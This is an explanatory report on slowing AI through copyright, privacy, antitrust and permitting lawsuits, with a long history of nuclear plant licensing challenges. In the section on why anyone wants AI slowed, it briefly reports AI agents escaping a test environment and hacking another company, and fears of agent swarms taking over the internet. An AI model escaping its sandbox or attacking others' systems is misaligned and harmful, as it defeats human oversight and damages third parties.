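# Slowing AI Through Copyright, Privacy, Antitrust and Permitting Law: Lessons from Obstruction Litigation

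## What obstruction litigation is and why it was proposed for AI

Obstruction litigation means lawsuits and permit challenges whose main value to the people who bring them is delay or added cost, whatever the legal claim. Opponents of nuclear power stations, coal plants and pipelines in the United States have used it for about half a century. Since 2022, some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have proposed using it against AI companies. The United States has no law that caps how capable an AI model may become, so such suits would have to rest on laws with other purposes, such as copyright, data protection, zoning or antitrust.

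Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published the fullest early version of the proposal in 2023. It urged people who fund AI safety work to pay for the copyright suits of artists and writers. Ellen reasoned that new AI laws might take a year or two to pass and that company lobbyists would weaken them, whereas copyright and privacy law already existed. AI companies had trained their models on books, art, photographs and personal data copied from the web without consent or payment. Ellen thought much of this was already illegal, most clearly in the European Union, where nobody had yet sued. American creators had filed six class actions but had little money, which safety funders could provide. Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, the American environmental group, which sued one coal plant after another over any violation its lawyers could find while Congress argued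 about the climate.

Ellen had already asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to back. *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* (2023) argues that slowing the companies would give safety researchers time to develop methods of controlling AI, or to find out that none exist. Ellen favoured injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) because they need neither new laws nor international cooperation. Suits over data would come first because Ellen thought those violations the easiest to prove. Suits over negligent uses of AI would follow, and environmental suits over computing hardware would come last because Ellen expected litigators to take years to get to them.

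Ellen asked for modest sums, starting with $40,000 for six months of coordination. If more came in, Ellen wanted $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case, $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI, and $48,000 for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing European routes. Another $40,000 would have gone to Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer. Ellen withheld some details so that the target companies could not prepare a defence, and warned that a badly prepared case could set a bad precedent. When Ellen later compiled *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*, a list that grew to at least fifteen, Trupia's suit had stalled and judges had thrown out parts of a few others.

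The idea was already circulating in 2022, when a contributor to an online discussion of AI risk suggested financing artists who objected to OpenAI's use of their pictures to train DALL-E 2, an image generator, much as the investor Peter Thiel had financed the suit that bankrupted the gossip publisher Gawker. The argument was that if a court made OpenAI license its training data, developers would have far less to train on and their models would improve more slowly. That December, a newcomer to the subject raised the same possibility in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* (2022). One reply in that thread suggested that people whose names an AI system recognizes could use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to ask what the company stores about them and then request its deletion.

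### Why anyone wants AI slowed

Safety-motivated slowing means trying to delay more capable AI so that safety research and regulation can catch up. The argument for it assumes that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that people would use extra time to close the gap. In support of the first assumption, Ellen argued in 2023 that the researchers who had worked longest on controlling very capable AI had made almost no progress and, as Ellen read them, thought the problem would take many decades at the current pace.

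Three years later, the heads of the companies were making a milder form of the argument themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risk can keep up. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed with him the same day.

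Opponents of a slowdown give several reasons. People who think catastrophe unlikely see only harm in a slowdown, and that harm could be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he concedes that not building it would deprive people of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. President Trump cited the rivalry with China, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Chinese state media meanwhile described the same proposal as an American plan to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the proposal as a grab for market position that would give Anthropic enormous economic power. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "Run as fast as you can," according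 to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about what happens during the delay. On the safety argument, a delay helps only if researchers and governments use the time and rivals don't overtake the companies that slowed. Amodei tries to meet both conditions by proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards among democracies, and an effort to bring in authoritarian governments. A copyright suit against one company might cause a delay, but it would put none of these measures in place, nor any other plan for using the time.

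Unrelated laws can also work against a slowdown. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

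### What a lawsuit can ask for

Some laws set substantive limits, meaning that they forbid an outcome. Copyright law, for example, forbids copying a protected book without permission unless an exception applies. Other laws leave the outcome open but impose procedural duties, such as studying the effects of an action, consulting the people affected or holding a hearing before going ahead. The best-known American example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their proposed actions. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a case about a ski resort on national forest land, the Supreme Court held that NEPA prescribes a process and does not dictate a result. An opponent who wins a NEPA case therefore gets a better study, after which the agency may approve the same project again. That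 is a real if limited victory for someone who cares about the study, but for someone who wants the project stopped, the months or years of delay may be most of the benefit.

Who makes the decision depends on the law involved. A federal agency licenses nuclear reactors. A city or county council usually decides whether a data centre, which houses the computers AI runs on, fits the local zoning rules. In Europe, a national data protection regulator can investigate a company after a single complaint. Ellen's list of suits includes one such complaint, to the Polish regulator, although it is not technically a lawsuit. Courts hear private disputes directly, as when an author sues a company for copying, and they also review agency and council decisions. When reviewing those decisions, judges mostly ask whether officials followed the law and gave adequate reasons, not whether the project is a good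 idea.

A plaintiff must first have standing, the right to bring the case at all. In US federal courts, the leading statement of this requirement is Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). The plaintiff must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, which the defendant caused and which a court ruling would probably remedy. A general fear about the future of humanity doesn't qualify. This explains much about the proposals of 2022 and 2023, because a donor worried about human extinction needs a plaintiff with a better chance of showing an injury, such as an illustrator whose pictures went into a training set.

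State courts set their own rules, and a November 2026 case shows how a group without an illustrator might proceed. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco and asked the judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which is broad partly because plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits object to include building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

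Private plaintiffs can sue under the California statute only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Advocacy groups often plead this kind of injury because a judge can otherwise dismiss the case before considering whether AI is dangerous. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November.

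The nonprofits want an injunction. Under eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a plaintiff who wins in federal court can get a permanent injunction only by showing an injury that money cannot repair and persuading the judge that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. For a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo until the court decides the case, the plaintiff must also show that it is likely to win. The injury requirement is a problem for the plan to slow AI through copyright, because unpaid licence fees look like a loss that money can repair.

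When a court finds that an agency approved something unlawfully, it usually cancels the approval (vacatur) and sends the decision back to the agency for correction (remand). If the court orders remand alone, the permit stays in force while the agency redoes its work, and the builder can often keep building. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, decides whether to vacate by weighing how serious the agency's error was against how much disruption cancellation would cause, a test from Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993). An opponent may therefore win every legal point and still gain almost no delay if the court remands without vacatur.

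Damages are money for harm already done. A company can usually pay them and carry on, unless the sum is large enough to change its plans. A settlement is a contract that ends the case on any terms both sides accept, such as a payment, a licence or a promise to change a practice. Most American civil cases end without a trial, many of them in a settlement. A settlement creates no precedent, so it does not bind other companies.

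### Winning, gaining time and raising the price

A reader of Ellen's plan defended it with a story about a coal plant. An environmental group wants to stop the plant because of its carbon emissions. The neighbours want to stop it because it will spoil their view, and they have noticed that the developer never got proper planning permission. Moving the plant ten miles away would satisfy the neighbours but would not reduce its emissions. The reader argued that the group would still be mad not to help the neighbours, because new sites are hard to find and a plant that loses its site may never get built.

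So one lawsuit can serve several aims, which can belong to different people. The neighbours want the judge to enforce the planning rules. The environmental group wants delay, and would prefer a long case that the neighbours eventually lose to a quick one that ends with the plant ten miles down the road. The case also burdens the developer with legal fees, nervous lenders and bad publicity, whoever wins.

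The proposals for AI emphasize these aims to different degrees. The 2022 proposal to finance artists' lawsuits depended on winning, because only a ruling that training requires a licence would cut off the data. Ellen wanted injunctions, but also described lawsuits as steady pressure on the companies. Another proposal from about the same time relied mostly on making AI development more expensive. A charity would give legal help to people harmed by chatbots, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does in internet freedom cases. Its author hoped this would not only help the victims but also scare off investors and new entrants and make AI companies less attractive places to work.

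The aims of plaintiffs and their backers can also conflict, most clearly in a settlement. Suppose an AI company offers a group of authors a good licence fee. The authors will probably accept, since that is what they sued for. But a backer who paid their lawyers in the hope of slowing AI would not get what they wanted, because the company would then be licensed to train on the authors' books.

Most plaintiffs in the relevant cases have their own interests at stake. Artists want payment, and many want a say in whether anyone trains on their work at all. People who live beside a proposed data centre want it built somewhere else. The four nonprofits do fear a catastrophe, but theirs is not obstruction litigation in the sense used here, because they asked the judge for a halt. Delay is the main interest of some of the backers. A copyright complaint with such a backer can be identical to one without,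 and the illustrator who signs it may never have thought about human extinction.

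## How a lawsuit turns into delay

A lawsuit delays a project only if something has to wait for the outcome. The simplest case is a project that needs a government permit before work starts. The sponsor (the company or public body that wants to build the project) applies, and the agency studies the application and approves it. An opponent then sues the agency, usually claiming that the study left something out.

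Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, explain that judges tend to defer to an agency on the questions it studied and are much stricter about the ones it skipped. Opponents therefore look for an alternative or an impact that the study doesn't mention. These omissions are easy to find, because nobody can study every possible route for a pipeline or every effect it might have.

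The opponent can also ask for a preliminary injunction to stop construction while the case is pending. Liu (2025), in *Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment*, collected 1,009 court cases over permits for renewable energy projects and power lines. In most of them, a developer was defending a permit it already held, and opponents asked for a halt in 47 percent of the federal cases of that kind. Asking costs opponents little more than lawyers' fees, while a mistaken injunction can delay the developer by months or years. IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster permitting, argues in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) that this imbalance encourages opponents to ask even when they expect to lose the case.

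Even if the judge refuses to halt the project, it may stop anyway. A sponsor that keeps building could end up with a structure it has no right to use, and its lenders share that risk. The data centre company CyrusOne can spend part of its credit line on new construction only once all permits and leases are in place, according to a source in Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026). Under terms like these, a sponsor that loses a permit loses access to that funding as well as the legal right to build.

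A lawsuit can cause a long delay whoever wins. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) reports a median of 18 months for environmental litigation that the project's opponent loses. Cases that go to appeal take an average of 4.2 years to resolve, according to McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting*. A Bloomberg Law opinion piece, *Kavanaugh urges NEPA course correction, courts should listen*, estimates that the sponsor typically loses about three years if the court cancels the approval.

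A sponsor can redesign the project or pay its opponents to drop the case instead of waiting out the lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson cite the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, where opponents won an injunction in 1972 after the state had cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979, and its promises included new housing that was expected to cost $300 million. The freeway was finished in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion, compared with an original budget of $500 million, though inflation explains part of the increase.

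Other sponsors move their projects, often before anyone sues. In Crux's *New survey* (2026), more than 80 percent of clean energy developers said they choose sites to avoid needing federal permits. Some sponsors give up, as the developer of Cape Wind did. It spent eight years getting permits for a wind farm off the Massachusetts coast and then six more in court. It won 31 of 32 lawsuits, according to IFP's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024), but by 2015 its investors were exhausted and the utilities had cancelled their contracts to buy the power, and it lost $100 million.

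### What waiting costs

Suppose a court halts construction of a half-built plant on which the sponsor has spent $4 billion, and investors expect a return of 10 percent a year. To satisfy them, the plant would have to be worth $4.4 billion after one year, $4.84 billion after two, $5.32 billion after three and $5.86 billion after four. A four-year halt therefore costs about $1.86 billion, even though no construction takes place.

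In general, a halt of T years costs S × ((1 + r)^T − 1), where S is the money already spent and r is the yearly return investors expect. At 5 percent the same halt costs $0.86 billion, and at 15 percent it costs about $3 billion. Adding lost revenue would count the same loss twice, at least for a plant that was going to earn about what its investors expected. Higher prices for the unfinished work are a separate loss. McKinsey estimates that construction costs can rise by 24 to 30 percent over the life of a project that goes through federal permitting.

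An opponent who wants to do damage therefore has a reason to wait until the sponsor has spent more. If the sponsor had spent only $200 million, a four-year halt would have cost it $93 million. IFP proposes that courts presume there is no urgent harm when a plaintiff waits more than 30 days after approval to seek an injunction, partly to discourage this tactic.

But waiting is also risky for the opponent, because judges are reluctant to cancel approvals for things that already exist. In 2019 the energy company Dominion switched on a power line across the James River in Virginia. Three days later an appeals court ruled that the environmental study behind its permit was inadequate. A lower court then sent the permit back to the agency without cancelling it (remand without vacatur), so the line kept running. Heavy spending also makes a sponsor less likely to quit. The $4 billion is spent whether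 or not the project is finished, so the sponsor compares only the cost of finishing with the revenue to come. Opponents probably have a better chance of killing a project if they sue early, and of making it expensive if they sue late.

The best measurement of what waiting is worth comes from housing. In Los Angeles, some landowners take a building plan through the whole permitting process and then sell the land with its permits. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) compares the prices of the same plots with and without permits. Developers paid 50 percent more for land with permits, or about $48 per square foot. At ordinary discount rates, much of that premium was for not having to wait. Within four years, 35 percent of comparable projects without permits had a finished building, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher for land with permits.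 The study measured ordinary permitting, so it supports the claim that builders pay heavily to avoid delay but doesn't show how much delay a lawsuit causes.

### Delay before anyone sues

Agencies and investors also react to lawsuits nobody has filed yet. An agency that expects a challenge studies everything an opponent might raise, a practice lawyers call litigation-proofing. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 environmental impact statements, the longest form of NEPA study, and most had fewer than 15 pages. By the 2010s the average final statement from federal agencies had 661 pages and another 1,042 of appendices, according to Bennon and Wilson. In Seven County, a 2025 case about an oil railway in Utah, the Supreme Court blamed the lower courts, writing that their rulings had "caused litigation-averse agencies to take evermore time" over each new study, according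 to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*.

Liu measured this reaction for one type of federal permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers issues for work affecting rivers and wetlands. Each additional past lawsuit lengthened later reviews by an average of 21 days, about a quarter of the usual review time. A ruling against a permit lengthened them by 206 days, but such rulings were rare in the data, so that estimate is less certain. When the ruling also set a precedent, the extra time disappeared. Liu thinks this is because the agency then knew what the law required and could stop guarding against every possibility.

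Developers reacted in much the same way. A history of lawsuits in a county cut the rate at which new wind and solar projects there joined the grid-connection queue by 4 percent, while a precedent raised it by 9 percent. A case that ends in a clear appeal ruling may make the whole industry surer of the rules and quicker to build, whichever side wins, so someone suing for delay would do better with many cases that never settle the law.

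Investors who fear a lawsuit ask for a higher return. Suppose nine in every hundred projects are halted for four years, as in the example above. The expected loss per project is 9 percent of $1.86 billion, or about $167 million, which is roughly 4 percent of the $4 billion invested. Nobody knows which nine projects will be halted, so investors want the extra return from all hundred. IFP calls this an "uncertainty tax". Some projects that would barely have been profitable without it are never proposed.

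This matters less when projects look very profitable, because a small surcharge won't deter investors who expect a much larger return. Opposition to data centres is now a credit risk, according to a property lawyer interviewed in Duane Morris' *Data center backlash fogs finance picture new projects*, and lenders ask whether a project's political support will last as long as its loan. But a senior banker told Idaho Business Review that investors are growing more comfortable pricing in the risk of cancellation, because demand is strong.

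People may also blame lawsuits for delays that have other causes. Resources' *Delays to wind and solar energy projects* examined data on American wind and solar plants and found that other factors may be bigger obstacles than environmental review. If a wind farm has to wait three years for a grid connection, a lawsuit during the same three years adds no delay.

### The effect on a whole industry

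Someone who wants to slow an industry cares more about the average delay across all projects than about the delay to any one of them. A rough estimate of that average is the product of the chance that a project faces a lawsuit, the chance that the lawsuit halts it, the length of the halt, and the share of halted projects that the industry can't replace with others. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

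0.3 × 0.3 × 4 years × 0.2 = 0.072 years, or about 26 days

Out of 100 projects, opponents challenge 30 in court and halt nine. The industry replaces most of those nine by building elsewhere or in another way, so fewer than two are lost. The average delay across all 100 projects is 26 days. If the industry could replace none of the nine, the average would be 0.36 years, or a little over four months.

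The first two values are close to what Bennon and Wilson report for American infrastructure, where 28 percent of large projects faced a lawsuit and an older federal survey counted 115 suits and 32 injunctions a year. Four years is on the long side. The replacement share is a guess, and changing it alone moves the estimate between 26 days and four months. It could be low, since the large technology companies kept increasing their spending even though local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data centres, worth $156 billion, in 2025, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

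The estimate also assumes that opponents halt projects roughly at random. If they halted only projects with no substitute, all nine halts would count and the average would return to four months. A few well-chosen suits could therefore cause more delay than many convenient ones, though the projects that are easiest to sue over are not necessarily the ones an industry can't do without. The estimate leaves out slower reviews and projects that nobody proposed, which would raise the total. It also ignores the overlap between halts and other waits, which would lower the total.

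### Four tests

Four questions follow from all this, and the answers for any particular law give a fair idea of how much delay to expect from it:

1. Does the activity need permission in advance?
2. Does the sponsor sink a lot of money before any revenue arrives?
3. Can the work move elsewhere?
4. Does the remedy stop the work, or only put a price on it?

A nuclear reactor and a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) get nearly opposite answers.

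A utility can't run a reactor without a federal licence, so an opponent only has to keep the approval from becoming final. Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train a model, so an opponent has to persuade a judge to intervene. Permit hearings also give people a place to fight about other things, and there is no such hearing for a training run. ArentFox Schiff's *Why Permits Have Become the Battleground for Energy, Data Centers, and Growth* describes permits as "proxies for broader disputes" about growth and fairness.

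A reactor takes years and billions of dollars to build before it sells any electricity, and a half-finished one has no other use. Interest piles up during a delay, as in the example. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the unfinished model along the way. After a halt, the developer could use the same chips for other work and later resume from the last copy. It would lose time against its competitors, which may hurt a good deal, but it wouldn't be paying for an idle plant.

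The reactor also has to stay where it is, whereas a developer can send a training run to a data centre in another state or country if it has enough chips there. And if one developer does stop, a rival may train a similar model a few months later, in which case people who fear the model gain only those months.

The remedy may matter most. A court that cancels a reactor's licence stops the reactor, but if an author whose book was used as training data wins only damages, the chance of a halt is close to zero. The expected delay is then also close to zero, because the estimate multiplies by that chance, even if the case lasts for years. Copyright and data protection law also allow harsher orders, including the destruction of copies or models, and a plan to slow AI through those laws depends heavily on how often courts and regulators issue such orders.

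The data center that houses the training run is much more like the reactor. It usually needs local permits, and its developer spends money early. Quinn Emanuel's *AI data center financing and litigation risks* reports that AI companies took in roughly $60 billion in 2025, while capital spending was about $400 billion. A court order that suspends a data center's permit stops construction. Unlike a reactor's sponsor, though, a company that needs computing power can often get it from a data center in another county.

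## Licensing and court challenges to nuclear power plants

The United States built nearly all of its nuclear power stations under rules that required a utility to get a federal construction permit before starting on the reactor and an operating licence before loading fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) granted both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The two steps suited a technology that engineers were still developing. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor's design was complete when the construction permit came up for decision. Engineers designed the rest during construction, and the NRC could demand changes throughout.

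A utility could therefore spend more than a billion dollars before it knew whether the NRC would let it operate the plant. At Diablo Canyon in California, a nearly finished reactor stood idle in 1979 while the NRC studied an earthquake fault two miles away, which nobody had considered when the construction permits were issued.

Opponents could challenge a plant at both steps. A construction permit required a public hearing before a three-member licensing board, and people with an interest in the plant could apply to become intervenors, outside parties with the right to contest the licence. Intervenors could demand documents and cross-examine the utility's experts. If they lost, they could go to an appeal board, then to the commissioners, then to a federal court. Years later they could ask for another hearing on the operating licence.

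These rights were expensive to use. *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, the economist Linda Cohen's study of licensing decisions from 1966 to 1978, reports that full participation in one construction hearing cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In one North Carolina case, a citizens' group filed 223 objections, and the board agreed to hear about a dozen. In another, the same group went without a lawyer and asked the board to take official notice of some journal articles on radiation. The board refused because the rules allowed that only for generally accepted facts, and the group could not present any of its radiation evidence.

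### Calvert Cliffs, 1971

Opponents won their first big victory in court. Baltimore Gas and Electric was building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. Local environmental groups worried about the warm water the plant would discharge into the bay, but their legal argument was procedural. They said the AEC's hearing rules violated NEPA, the environmental review law that had taken effect in January 1970. The rules let a licensing board ignore any environmental problem that no party had raised, and the AEC had put off applying NEPA to many plants already under way.

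On July 23, 1971, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that the AEC had to weigh environmental costs itself at each stage. The court wrote that the agency was not "simply to sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise environmental issues. The AEC had until then looked mainly at radiation. It now had to examine what Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) called "conventional" environmental effects for every plant, and compare each proposed reactor with other fuels and other sites. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling also put every other federal agency on notice.

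The AEC had to review plants that were running, under construction and waiting for a permit at the same time. Licensing did pause, but it resumed for some plants well before eighteen months had passed, so Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* seems to overstate the pause when it says the AEC halted all nuclear licensing for eighteen months. In Cohen's sample, the AEC issued eight construction permits in 1970, four in 1971 and nine in 1972, as well as six operating licences in 1972. Congress helped by letting the AEC grant temporary operating licences without a NEPA review for about a year.

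The groups that brought the case did not stop the plant. The utility wrote its environmental statement, the AEC licensed the first reactor in 1974, and the reactor started producing power in 1975. Most of the delay affected other companies' projects.

### Seabrook, 1972 to 1990

In 1972, Public Service Company of New Hampshire announced two reactors at Seabrook, on the Atlantic coast, which it expected to cost a little under $1 billion in total. Two regional groups, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, intervened. Many of their members opposed any reactor, but the argument that interrupted the work most was about the cooling system, which would draw in seawater and return it much warmer, near a salt marsh and clam beds.

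The NRC issued construction permits in July 1976. That November, the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its approval of the cooling system, and early in 1977 the NRC suspended most of the work. The head of the EPA approved the design in June 1977, but a federal appeals court set that approval aside in February 1978 because he had relied on evidence the opponents had no chance to answer. The NRC stopped construction again in July, the EPA approved the design again in August, and construction resumed. A 1978 article in the Cato Institute's archive called this a "regulatory shuttlecock" that had delayed the project by more than half a year. In spring 1977, the Clamshell Alliance, a protest group that thought the legal route had failed, occupied the site, and police arrested more than 1,400 people.

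The financial damage came later and had several causes. In 1979, New Hampshire barred the company from charging customers for a plant that wasn't yet running, so the company had to keep borrowing at the very high interest rates of the time. It abandoned the second reactor in 1984 and finished the first in 1986.

By then, a new rule had given opponents a much stronger objection than the cooling system. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required workable emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a plant. Part of Seabrook's zone lay in Massachusetts, and in 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit a plan, arguing that the crowded summer beaches could not be evacuated in time. The finished reactor sat idle for more than three years while interest on it accumulated.

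The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, the first investor-owned American electric utility to do so since the Depression. The NRC had meanwhile changed its rule to let it accept a utility's own emergency plan when a state refused to cooperate. Seabrook received its full-power licence in March 1990 and entered commercial service that August. The single reactor cost about $6.6 billion. The plant's opponents had helped to bankrupt the company, but they failed to stop the reactor, which continued to supply New England with electricity under new owners.

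### Shoreham, where a county and a state said no

Opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island kept a finished reactor from operating. The Long Island Lighting Company applied for a construction permit in 1968, and a contested hearing helped delay the permit until 1973. Design changes and labour trouble then slowed the work. A research institute that served state utility regulators expected the plant to cost at least five times the first estimate (NRRI 1980), and it ended up costing about $5.5 billion.

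Suffolk County had once supported the plant. In February 1983, its legislature decided that no evacuation plan could protect residents, so the county would not adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. They pointed out that Long Island is narrow and has few main roads, so people east of the plant would have to drive towards it to escape. They also cited Three Mile Island, where Pennsylvania's governor had advised only pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, but well over 100,000 people had gone. Some officials may simply have wanted the reactor gone, but the traffic problem was real, and they did not have to prove their motives. The NRC had written its rule on the assumption that local governments would cooperate, and Suffolk County refused.

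The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and broadcast warnings. A New York court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no power to do the work of the police. That year the NRC let the plant run tests at up to 5 percent of full power, which made the reactor radioactive and so raised the cost of dismantling it.

In 1989, the company agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar and never run it, in exchange for higher electricity rates and tax relief. A few weeks later, the NRC granted the plant a full-power licence. Customers paid for most of the plant.

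Shoreham is the strongest example of success for opponents of nuclear power. Private intervenors had fought the plant for more than a decade without stopping it. The county and the state succeeded mainly by controlling something the licence required, rather than through a lawsuit.

### California's economic argument

California's legislature went further and blocked plants that nobody had yet proposed. In 1976 it amended the state's energy law to bar certification of any new nuclear plant until the federal government had approved a working method for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The legislature acted shortly before voters rejected Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power more severely.

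Two utilities challenged the California law in court. The Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government sole control over radiation safety, so a state law about the dangers of waste would have been invalid. California argued that its reason was economic. With nowhere to send used fuel, a plant's storage pools would fill up and it might have to shut down, which made reactors a financial risk for electricity customers. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in April 1983 in Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that Congress left questions of need, reliability and cost to the states.

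Few people thought that cost was the only reason. *PG&E and Silkwood*, an article on the ruling, describes the law as resting "ostensibly" on economics. The justices declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because a state that disliked nuclear power could get the same result by finding, one plant at a time, that it didn't need the electricity. The legal scholar Tarlock (1983) approved of the outcome but criticized the Court for giving little guidance on how to separate cost from safety. The Court accepted the state's economic rationale, but a day earlier, in Metropolitan Edison v. PANE, it had refused to make the NRC study the fear that a restart at Three Mile Island would cause among neighbours.

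The plants then under construction in California were exempt and went ahead. San Diego's utility abandoned its proposed Sundesert plant in 1978 after failing to get an exemption, and no utility has started a new nuclear plant in the state since. The California law had a more lasting effect than any of the hearings, by stopping projects before anyone had spent much money on them.

### How much delay the challenges caused

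Supporters of nuclear power at the time blamed the intervenors for delays. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* reported the complaint that the intervenors' delaying tactics wasted much of the twelve to fifteen years it took to build an American plant, while Canada could build a reactor in six.

Ehrlich tried to measure this for Congress. The study defined delay as the gap between the target date and the actual date. For the licensing stage it used 24 projects that received construction permits between mid-1974 and the end of 1977, and for the construction stage, 84 reactors under construction in August 1977. Ehrlich sorted the delays by cause and telephoned utilities and NRC staff when the records were insufficient.

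Licensing ran an average of ten months past a 21-month target. Most of the overrun came from disputes between the NRC and the utility over safety and site conditions, which took about six months. Public participation also took about six months, although the two overlapped, because an intervenor's question could lengthen the staff's own review. Construction delays were much larger, averaging 26 months per reactor, and hearings had little to do with them:

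| Cause of construction delay | Average months per reactor | Share of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility lowered its forecast of demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| NRC, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

NRC actions accounted for only about two of the five months in the third row. Most of the rest came from court decisions and state referendums. In 1976, for instance, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, and the Union Electric Company had to postpone its two Callaway reactors.

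Adding the two stages gives about 36 months of delay per reactor. Even if intervenors caused all six months of the participation delay and opponents caused every court and referendum delay, their share would be about nine months, or a quarter. This is probably an overestimate, because of the overlap in licensing. Ehrlich also warned that one delay can hide another, because a utility that was short of money had no reason to hurry the NRC. The utilities set the construction target dates themselves, and those dates may have been optimistic.

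Cohen examined the hearings for 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases that boards had decided before 1977, 18 percent drew no opposition and a third drew a well-funded opponent. Cohen recorded the outcome of each issue that intervenors raised. Excluding procedural complaints, the boards rejected the intervenors' position, ruled the issue out or sent it elsewhere in 87 of 103 instances. Intervenors won only four major victories, all on environmental issues. They won nothing on accidents, evacuation or security, because the boards treated all 32 of those issues as general questions that did not belong in a hearing about one plant.

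Cohen then estimated what made licensing slow, with a regression that adds up separate effects:

licensing time = 15.1 months + an amount for the year of application + an amount for each kind of issue raised

The 15.1 months is the expected time for an uncontested application filed in 1966. An application filed in 1970 took 13.7 months longer, at a time when the AEC was swamped with applications and the reviews that Calvert Cliffs had required. Raising an accident issue added 11.2 months, quality assurance or emergency planning 7.1, and a complaint about the environmental statement 6.4. An application filed in 1970 that drew an accident issue would take about 40 months, compared with 29 for one that drew none of these issues. Procedural complaints, the kind of thing people mean by dilatory tactics, had no measurable effect (an estimated change of minus 3.7 months, with a standard error of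 2.9).

Intervenors usually lost, but their cases took longer when they argued about something the regulators were unsure of. Cohen attributes the delay to staff and boards examining a plant more closely once someone had raised a serious question about it. The regression can't rule out, however, that intervenors raised accident issues at plants that would have been hard to approve anyway.

Litigation also slowed plants that had no opponents. Nobody contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville application, but it was approved about seven months late. Court rulings on nuclear waste in other cases caused three months of that delay by leading the NRC to suspend all licensing in August 1976. The Supreme Court later overturned those rulings in the Vermont Yankee case. Slow administration caused most of the remaining delay. For example, the NRC took 33 days to print a short notice that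 should have taken a week.

### Why reactors became so expensive

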